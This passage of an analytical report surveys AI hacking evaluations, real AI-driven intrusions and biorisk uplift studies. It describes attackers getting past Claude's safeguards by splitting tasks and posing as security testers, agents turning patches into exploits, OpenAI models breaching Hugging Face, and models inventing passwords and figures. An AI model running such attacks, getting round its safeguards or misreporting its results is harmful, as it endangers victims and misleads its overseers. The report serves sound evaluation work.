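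On this benchmark, Irregular measured an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios. Here again, a small improvement on each step can produce a large one over the whole attack. If each scenario had 20 equally difficult, independent steps (an illustrative number), a rise in the success rate per step from 93.7% to 97.4% would explain the whole improvement.

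Astra's result is stronger evidence of a new stage than a high score on puzzles, because the scenarios require an agent to choose between routes and recover from its mistakes. But ten scenarios from one firm are a small sample, and Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce the defences and human behaviour of a real organisation.

### A trial on a real university network

In late 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues avoided that problem in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* by using a real network. They recruited ten security professionals to look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to AI agents, including two versions of ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which a supervising model sends out other agents to investigate several targets at once.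 Everyone began with an ordinary student's access, and the researchers compared ten hours of work from each professional with ten hours from each version of ARTEMIS.

The researchers gave points for the severity of each vulnerability and for the skill needed to find and exploit it. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 vulnerabilities it submitted were real. The other version, which used GPT-5 throughout, beat five of the professionals, but only 55% of its reports were valid.

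The stronger version of ARTEMIS, which came second, cost $59 an hour to run, almost the same as a professional, who costs about $60. Lin and colleagues point out that ARTEMIS could run for $18 an hour, but that was the weaker version.

Some of the agents' mistakes were elementary. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to some systems with default passwords, when the login had failed and the site had sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. Its preference for text commands helped in another case. The professionals gave up on an old server because its encryption was outdated and their browsers would not load its pages, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in.

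Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities that it had missed. It found each of them at least once, so its main problem was noticing them rather than exploiting them. The trial used 2025 models, which are far behind today's best, so newer ones would very likely do better.

The trial mostly tested the ability to find ways into the network, and less what an intruder does next. The best professionals tended to use one break-in to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported what it had found and moved on. The trial therefore complements AISI's ranges, where the agents had to complete a long attack, but on a purpose-built network.

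It also gives a way to check the complaint that simulated networks are unrealistically weak. The university scanned its systems for vulnerabilities every month and had strict patching rules. Even so, each of the ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them system-level or administrator access. A network that is well run by ordinary standards can still contain machines about as easy to attack as those in a simulated network.

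### Access and active defenders

In AISI's ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, so they don't test how an attacker gets in. Liu and colleagues tested this step separately by giving agents only the web addresses of 15 real applications, which had 110 known vulnerabilities between them. GPT-5.5 found an average of 16% of the vulnerabilities per attempt, but an attacker may need only one. Over three attempts, it found at least one vulnerability in 12 of the 15 applications, although not all of the vulnerabilities it found would let an intruder into the network behind the application.

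An attacker may also find that someone else has already done this part. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by using an earlier model's progress against the same target.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limit. AISI's original two ranges have no security staff and no software that blocks suspicious behaviour, so an agent can set off alarms without consequence and keep retrying a difficult step until its tokens run out. On a monitored network, repeated failed logins might get it locked out. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The university trial had a similar limit, because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally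 have blocked.

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. By late October, it had announced no results from a range with active defenders on its blog. AISI's newer, hardened network, which OpenAI's models solved, also had no human defenders watching it.

Other researchers have tested agents against some defences. Liu and colleagues put antivirus software and honeypots, which are fake targets that raise an alarm when touched, in some of their ranges. In selected ranges, an AI defender also watched for signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins. When the antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could often change the file enough to get it through. But the agents repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs, so human defenders would have had a good chance of noticing them. Irregular's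 scenarios also include monitoring tools that respond to an attacker, but the firm's published score doesn't isolate their effect. In Irregular's separate test of evading defences, Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%, although Astra was much better at almost everything else.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested active defence most directly, in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They found that existing ranges offered less and less resistance to an AI attacker, so they added AI defenders that strengthened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded in real time. The attacker's success rate fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario, and in several set-ups the defenders stopped it completely.

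This is good evidence that a high score on an undefended range overstates what the same agent could do against an alert opponent, but it doesn't show that defenders generally win. In the worst case, the attacker still succeeded more than half the time, and few organisations have an AI agent guarding their network around the clock. As Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out, attackers and defenders draw on the same abilities, so better models should strengthen both sides. A small firm that doesn't use them for defence would face stronger attackers with no better protection.

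## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Evidence of whether anyone is using AI to attack real victims comes from companies and government agencies that investigate intrusions, since tests on simulated networks can't show this. These investigators usually see only part of what happened. For example, a victim may have traces of the intrusion but no way to tell whether a person or a model typed the commands. An AI company can read the commands its model wrote, but may not know what happened to the victim.

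### Claude Code in an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

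Human operators chose the targets and built a scaffold that split each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate alone. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did most of the remaining work, which included mapping networks, finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, trying stolen passwords on other machines and sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators decided when Claude could exploit a flaw, use the passwords or copy data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to get into a network, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack.

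Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this partly on the pace, which reached several operations per second, far faster than a person could type. The pace is good evidence that people weren't entering the commands, but much weaker evidence that the group could have managed without experts, because a few minutes of an expert's judgement may matter more than hours of scanning.

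Claude also invented results. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools. It was well funded and professionally run, so it could probably have carried out such intrusions before, with more staff. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can replace much of a skilled team's labour, but not that an unskilled person could use it to carry out such intrusions. Anthropic could see the AI's part in unusual detail because the group was using its model, but it could not see what the group did with other companies' models. It also did not name any victims who could confirm the account.

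### A criminal zero-day, and an intrusion nobody ordered

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check (often a code sent to a phone) that follows a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, so the flaw was much less dangerous than one that lets anyone in.

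The flaw was a logic error, the kind that crash detectors miss. The tool's developer had written an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have.

Google inferred the AI's role from the exploit itself, without seeing the criminals' exchanges with a model. The exploit was a script full of textbook-style explanations, with a severity score that no one had assigned to the flaw. Google is highly confident that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, and does not believe the model was its own Gemini. The script is better evidence that a model helped exploit the flaw than that it helped find it, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, with much the same result. Google also argues that language models are good at spotting this kind of error, which makes it plausible that AI found the flaw but doesn't prove it.

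The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google reported the flaw to the tool's makers and thinks it may have stopped the attack in time. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with the exploit. Google has not linked any damage to the exploit.

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models acting without human direction found a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, which used ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the cause. This is the best-attested case here because both companies agree on what happened. It is strong evidence of what the models can do, but no criminal or spy was involved.

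### exploit_agent

The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes an attack system that needs no human approval between reading a software update and launching an exploit. Google's analysts found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. They call it exploit_agent, and it consists of several AI agents connected to both leading commercial models and models running on the operator's own machines.

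exploit_agent targets popular web applications, the programs that run websites. When the makers of one release a patch, it compares the code before and after. Suppose, in an invented example, that a photo-gallery program lets visitors upload pictures but never checks that the file really is a picture. The patch adds a line that makes this check. Anyone who compares the two versions will see the new line, and can work out what is wrong with every copy of the program that lacks it. exploit_agent then drafts an exploit for the old version and launches it.

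Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first case her team had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate the whole sequence of finding a vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to break in (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*). When Google published its previous report about two months earlier, it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

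Other investigators had already described agents that attacked without supervision, so "first" depends on what counts as full automation. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* describes a July 2026 attack driven largely by Hermes, an open-source agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another attacker who ran Hermes with a DeepSeek model. That agent scanned more than 460 targets and broke into at least three organisations, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). It looked for vulnerabilities by itself but downloaded its exploits from the internet, while exploit_agent went further and wrote its own.

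People still built the system, supplied the keys that gave it access to the models and probably chose the kind of victim, since the records on the server suggest a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. This may have been an early trial, because Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a comment in Russian labelled the keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot".

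The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for the later steps of an intrusion. Some scripts explored a victim's network or guessed passwords. Others installed webshells, which are hidden back doors on a web server, or removed the webshells of rival hackers. Google described what these scripts could do but did not make clear whether the agents or a person ran them. There is good evidence that exploit_agent automated the break-in, but much less that it could complete an attack.

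It is also unclear how well exploit_agent worked. Google didn't name any victims or say how many there were. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not explicitly link the stolen data to any exploit the system had written. The operator could have obtained some of the data in other ways, such as guessing passwords. A system that fails 999 times in 1,000 and one that usually succeeds could both leave behind a server like this. Many AI-written exploits do fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used for many websites, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online.

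exploit_agent worked on n-days, flaws that the makers had already fixed, so it is an example of autonomy without novelty. A website whose owner had installed the patch in time was safe from that exploit. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* gives Google's explanation of why attackers prefer to use AI this way. To find a zero-day, a model has to search a whole program for something that may not be there. For an n-day, it mainly needs to read the two versions of the code and the makers' notes on what changed.

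The models in the ExploitBench test had the same head start, and the best of them wrote working exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, probably a much harder target than most web applications. Those results made it likely that some attacker had managed something like exploit_agent. Its discovery confirms that at least one attacker has combined the steps and used them on real websites.

The main consequence for defenders is that they have less time to patch. An owner who updates within a day or two is fairly safe if a person needs several days to turn a patch into an exploit, but is exposed for most of that time if an agent can do it in an hour. In May, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had already asked organisations to take no more than 12 hours, where feasible, to fix known flaws that attackers were using on internet-facing systems. This is close to the milder change that Epoch AI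 described, in which owners have to patch much faster to stay as safe as before.

### Known methods at higher speed

Google announced exploit_agent with the words "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". But its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", rather than using groundbreaking methods (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

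Two other campaigns from 2026, both with better figures than exploit_agent, support his view. In April, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) described an attacker who used Claude Code to help run an operation against a single known flaw. The operation scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900. In a later campaign, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a program offices use to manage printers. The security firm GreyNoise counted 395 victim organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on the first victim's server in just under four hours. Once the wider campaign began, the attacker broke into at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds.

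The 26 seconds are less impressive than they sound because an ordinary script can fire a working exploit at thousands of machines, and attackers did this long before language models existed. The AI contributed in the four hours before those 26 seconds, when the attacker had to get an exploit working and build a list of targets. The published figures don't establish whether the attacker lacked skill or whether a human team would have reached far fewer victims. Either finding would make the PaperCut campaign strong evidence that money for computing now limits attacks more than skill does.

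The FBI's alert of 13 November warns that ARTEX, a free kit that connects AI models to hacking tools, lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns against several targets at once. In some of the intrusions, attackers went from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, against South Korean financial institutions, they took the personal information of about 67,000 people. If unskilled people carried out these attacks, it would be a serious sign that attackers no longer need experts. But the FBI's warning about expertise describes what the kit makes possible, and skilled attackers may also want a free, fast tool.

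Google says these tools make attackers faster but easier to detect, because agents left to run unchecked generate unusual traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. The FBI also found ARTEX noisy, but so fast that defenders have little time to respond before the attackers achieve their aim. An alarm is therefore of limited use to an organisation whose security staff will not read it until the next morning.

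### Counts of exploited zero-days

Individual cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common, so totals are useful too. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. In September 2026, the group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) updated its count through August. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that the average rose from about 8 zero-days a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone.

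The table shows these figures alongside Google's yearly totals, which SecurityWeek reported. The total for January to July 2026 is approximate because it was calculated by multiplying the rounded monthly average by eight and subtracting August's total.

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| January–July 2026 | about 66 | about 9.4 |
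| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

Much of the rise comes from August. If zero-days turned up independently of one another, chance alone would produce, about one time in six, a gap at least as large as the one between 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. The August figure is far too high to be chance on the same assumption, but the assumption is poor, because one group of attackers may use several flaws in a single campaign and one company may disclose several at once. Google warns in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) that such events can easily move the monthly counts.

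The increase is probably real. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 132 exploited zero-days, well above the range of 60 to 100 a year that TechInformed gives for the five years up to 2025. But the counts can't show how much of this is due to AI, because they don't record how attackers found the flaws. Investigators had linked fewer than half of the 2025 zero-days to any known attacker, let alone to the attacker's tools. Companies that sell spyware to governments were among the main users that year, and more business for them would raise the count even without AI. Better detection would also raise it, because a zero-day is counted only when somebody notices it.

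Nobody knows what the 2026 figure would have been without AI. If it would have stayed at the 2025 level, AI could account for the whole increase of about 28 zero-days over eight months. If it would have fallen, as it did by 22 between 2023 and 2024, AI could account for more than the whole increase. The figure might also have risen just as much for other reasons.

Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, sees two possible explanations for why the rise is small. AI may be good at exploiting known flaws but not yet able to find many important unknown ones, or attackers may be finding plenty of zero-days with AI and keeping them secret. He thinks secrecy is less likely, because so many security researchers are searching with AI too. That reasoning is plausible, but searches by Anthropic and others have already shown that AI can find many serious flaws. A third possibility is that attackers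 have little need for zero-days while so many machines remain unpatched.

The number of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Subtracting the zero-days leaves roughly three n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026, so exploited n-days more than doubled while exploited zero-days rose by less than half. This is what one would expect if many attackers were using AI to turn patches into exploits, though Google says only that this is possible. Companies also disclosed twice as many flaws in August as in January, which gave attackers more to choose from. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) notes that attackers were seen exploiting only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

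### Who reports attacks, and which ones come to light

The well-documented exploit_agent case shows that attackers can automate the path from a patch to an attempted break-in. To estimate how often this happens, investigators would need something like a random sample of attacks and a reliable way to tell which ones involved AI, and they have neither. An exploit looks much the same to the victim whether a person or a model wrote it, unless it contains clues like those in the criminals' script. Hultquist said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This may well be right, but it is an assumption, and it covers everything from translating emails to running whole intrusions.

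It is even harder to say what would have happened without AI. Google says the break-ins it describes still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and attackers were exploiting both before they had agents. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The espionage campaign in which Claude carried out most of the operation took place that same year. Both accounts can be true, because an attack that uses AI might have succeeded without it.

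The companies that report these cases also sell AI products. Google promoted its AI security products alongside its account of exploit_agent, and Anthropic used its report on the espionage campaign to argue that defenders need models like Claude. This commercial interest is a good reason to distrust words like "era" and "fundamental shift", but a weaker reason to doubt the details, since Anthropic admitted that its own product had carried out the attacks and both companies reported weaknesses that made the attacks sound less frightening. The FBI and CERT-In, which have no AI products to sell, also describe familiar weaknesses that attackers now exploit faster.

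Companies can also have reasons to keep quiet. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI after it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Other companies may conclude that admitting to such an incident is expensive, in which case the public record would understate how often these incidents occur.

Most of the known cases involve careless attackers. Investigators learned about exploit_agent, the operation with 900 victims and the attack on Thailand's finance ministry because the operators had left their servers open. In the case Unit 42 studied, the agent exposed the attacker's files by starting a file server in its home directory. An attacker who secures the server and tells the agent to work slowly could avoid these mistakes. The best-run operations are therefore probably missing from the record, and the known cases may make attackers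 look less capable than they are.

The only AIs in these cases that found a zero-day and used it on a victim without human help were OpenAI's own models, during a test. The lack of other cases is more reassuring about criminals than about intelligence services. Criminals who used zero-days against thousands of organisations would have trouble hiding it, because some of the victims would investigate and share what they found, but an intelligence service that used one against a handful of targets could go unnoticed for years.

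## Why hacking ability is easier to measure in advance than biological ability

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a copy of the target and seeing whether it breaks in. They don't have to wait for records of real attacks, which come late and leave out the best-run operations. AI companies also worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI's framework rates that danger with the same two levels it uses for cybersecurity, High and Critical. But testers can't responsibly make a weapon to find out whether a model can help with one.

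Testers can look for dangerous hacking abilities directly, while in biology they mostly look for things that ought to go along with dangerous abilities. So when tests find no sign that risk has entered a new stage, that is better evidence in cybersecurity than in biology that the stage hasn't been reached.

### What makes a hacking test easy to run

A program can check whether a hacking attempt worked, so a test can be scored without anyone judging how dangerous the model looks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Sandbox Bench, in which a model has to retrieve flags from 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

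Machines can count living cells and read DNA, but somebody first has to grow the sample. Test designers who want to skip the laboratory need a substitute for those measurements. In one OpenAI test, models designed DNA sequences for certain proteins to bind to, and other AI models predicted how well each design would work. OpenAI has retired this test because it was concerned that a high score might come to mean only that a model had learned to copy the predicting models' mistakes.

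Testers can also measure hacking ability on the same software everyone else uses. In a test for OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to build its first working chain of exploits for escaping a browser's sandbox. OpenAI's experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They gave Astra the official release, and it adapted its attack in another 12 hours, so the result applied to the browser that people actually have on their computers.

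A biological test has to replace the dangerous thing with a harmless one, and the safer the substitute, the more the tester has to guess about the real thing. OpenAI's tests for the Critical level include one on viruses that infect only bacteria and one on virus-like particles that cannot reproduce. OpenAI acknowledges that both are less relevant to the threat than the real design problem would be.

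Hacking tests are also faster than biology experiments. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find a flaw in a hardened operating system and use it to take full control. Testers can run many attempts side by side and start again the next day. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, OpenAI gave Astra four attempts at each of 262 challenges, or 1,048 in all. Biology experiments are slower because cells take time to grow, and a failure in the second week means losing two weeks.

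In a hacking test, the model can also do the whole job. OpenAI's experts, for example, supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. A language model can't handle samples itself, so a biology lab test measures a person and a model together. If they fail, the model may have given bad advice, or the person may have asked the wrong question or spilled the sample. Robots could remove some of this uncertainty, but then the result would also depend on how well the robots worked.

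Finally, a successful hacking test can make the world safer. OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it found, and sent the findings to the software's makers. The human body cannot be patched in this way, so a tester who produced a workable design for a dangerous virus would have to keep it secret. A partial exception is a test in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* of whether a model can get round the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, since suppliers could fix a gap in that screening.

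### Questions for virologists

Most tests of biological ability consist of questions instead of tasks. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work, including tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Each question describes a problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model has to pick every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024.

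Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. Anthropic reports 56% for Claude Mythos 5, and Astra's score was almost the same. OpenAI uses this test and three others to decide whether a model is High in biology, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For three of the tests, the threshold is the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of the other experts. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the threshold is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

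| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the last column, OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper limit on the model's knowledge. It trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model knew the answer. Astra's scores on the tacit knowledge test correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. It scores 63% and misses the threshold if refusals count as wrong, but scores 90% and passes if they count as right. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its own scores, a method that would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. A model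 may also refuse during a hacking test, but the tester can usually switch to a version that doesn't refuse and see whether the attack works.

The tests for the Critical level have a different weakness, which is that nobody knows what score should cause alarm. In one, a model must predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI chose the threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting one is difficult. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. That is somewhat reassuring, but the thresholds are informed guesses about where danger begins, whereas an exploit that takes over a browser is clearly dangerous without one.

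### Experts as judges

Developers also ask specialists to work with a model and judge how much it helps. Anthropic ran such an exercise with Mythos 5 on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each of the six teams paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. After 16 hours, independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

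Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model could replace rare expertise, but it is weaker than it sounds. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the model's help, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with equal ability. But with only three teams of each kind, the exercise could easily have missed a real advantage for the specialists. Every team also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how the generalists would have done without it, and the 40 to 95 days are an estimate.

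Expert judges can also disagree. Anthropic reports that when three chemistry experts assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, two found it about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a score of 0. They may have asked it for different things or used it with different skill. An evaluator can't check such ratings simply by repeating the test, as they could with an exploit.

Expert judgement can assess parts of the problem that no automatic test covers. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5 favoured needlessly complicated designs, stated invented figures as confidently as real ones, and often went ahead with a plan even after spotting a flaw in it. Questions with fixed answers would probably not have revealed any of these habits.

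### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI developers for Epoch AI. They found that models quickly reached near-perfect scores on most of the published question sets, and that these scores were hard to interpret. A model that scores badly probably adds little danger, but one that scores well might be able to guide an amateur through biological work or might only be good at answering questions.

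They thought the Virology Capabilities Test was the most informative of the common question sets, because it concentrates on practical know-how. They were more critical of a set that plants errors in published procedures, since a real attacker could look up the correct version. The same objection applies to OpenAI's adaptation of that set.

Many of the other evaluations were too poorly described to assess. For Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25%. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a fivefold improvement, which would be 125%, and Ho and Berg could not tell whether the scale went that high. Developers have good reason to hide details that might help an attacker, but knowing the range of a scale would hardly do so. Ho and Berg found nothing published about biological testing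 by four of the eight developers.

Ho and Berg's most important objection was that the evaluations left out the physical work. Sceptics about AI and biological weapons argue that an amateur would lack the manual skill for laboratory work or would never get access to a suitable laboratory. No set of questions can refute this. Ho and Berg suspected that the sceptics overstated the importance of manual skill, and pointed out that plenty of people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make such weapons, but could not rule it out either, so Anthropic was still largely right to tighten its safeguards.

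*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that trials with people in real laboratories would be the strongest evidence, but defends question sets as a weaker form of evidence. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the two as equivalent.

### A trial with 153 novices

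Two studies from early 2026 show how far apart the rungs can be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biological problems to solve at a computer. They got about 5% right with ordinary internet access and more than 17% with AI. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The AI made no clear difference on one long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, presumably because the paper already contained much of what the AI would have added.

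The other study took place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

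The tasks followed the main stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. After a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes, the participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. A fifth task was to measure genetic material. The researchers told participants the goal of each task but not the method, and offered no help. Participants also had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

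Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The rest of the data suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing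 how few people had finished, so it is less convincing than the comparison they had registered in advance.

Before the trial, knowledge tests had suggested a larger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an account by a co-author of the trial. Knowing an answer seems to be very different from getting a beginner to use it. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a beginner was unlikely to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of one.

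The trial can't establish the worst case. Better models have come out since, a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and people are getting more practice with AI. On the other hand, an attacker who started from nothing would have a harder time than the participants, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and no participant had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

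Success was also harder to define than in a hacking test, where the flag that contestants must find doesn't need to be adjusted afterward. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, the researchers reasonably lowered the required yield of virus to a fifth of the original figure, because they had provided too little starting material to expect more.

### The price of detecting a small improvement

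Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Suppose instead that testers want to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%. This could be a small difference in a laboratory and a large one for public safety. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real improvement of this size. A standard formula for the number of attempts in each group is

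n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The bracket measures how much luck affects each group's result, and the last term measures the gap between them. With 0.05 and 0.10, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so n is 7.84 × 55, or about 430.

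In a cyber range, this comparison would take 430 runs with an older model and 430 with a newer one. Each 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so all 860 would cost about $73,000. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, they would cost about $1,000. The runs can happen at the same time if there are enough computers.

The laboratory comparison needs 860 people for weeks. If each of them worked the same 156 hours as Active Site's volunteers, the total would be about 134,000 hours. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, or roughly $12,400 per person. At that rate, 860 people would cost nearly $11 million, though the true figure might be lower because some costs, such as designing the tasks, don't grow with the number of people. With the 153 people in the actual trial, a trial like this would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about one time in five.

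According to METR, time and a shortage of people who can run such a trial are bigger obstacles than money. The trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. That would help with models that a company can restrict later, but an open-weight model can't be recalled if a trial finds it dangerous six months after its release.

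However, all 860 runs bought with the $73,000 would attack the same simulated network, so they would give a precise success rate on that network but only weak evidence about others. The 860 people would at least differ in the ways that real novices do. A fair test of general hacking ability would need many different networks, which take months to build. AISI has usually given each model ten runs on a range, so it could make its margins of error much narrower at modest cost by adding runs, but adding networks would probably be more useful.

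### Deciding under doubt

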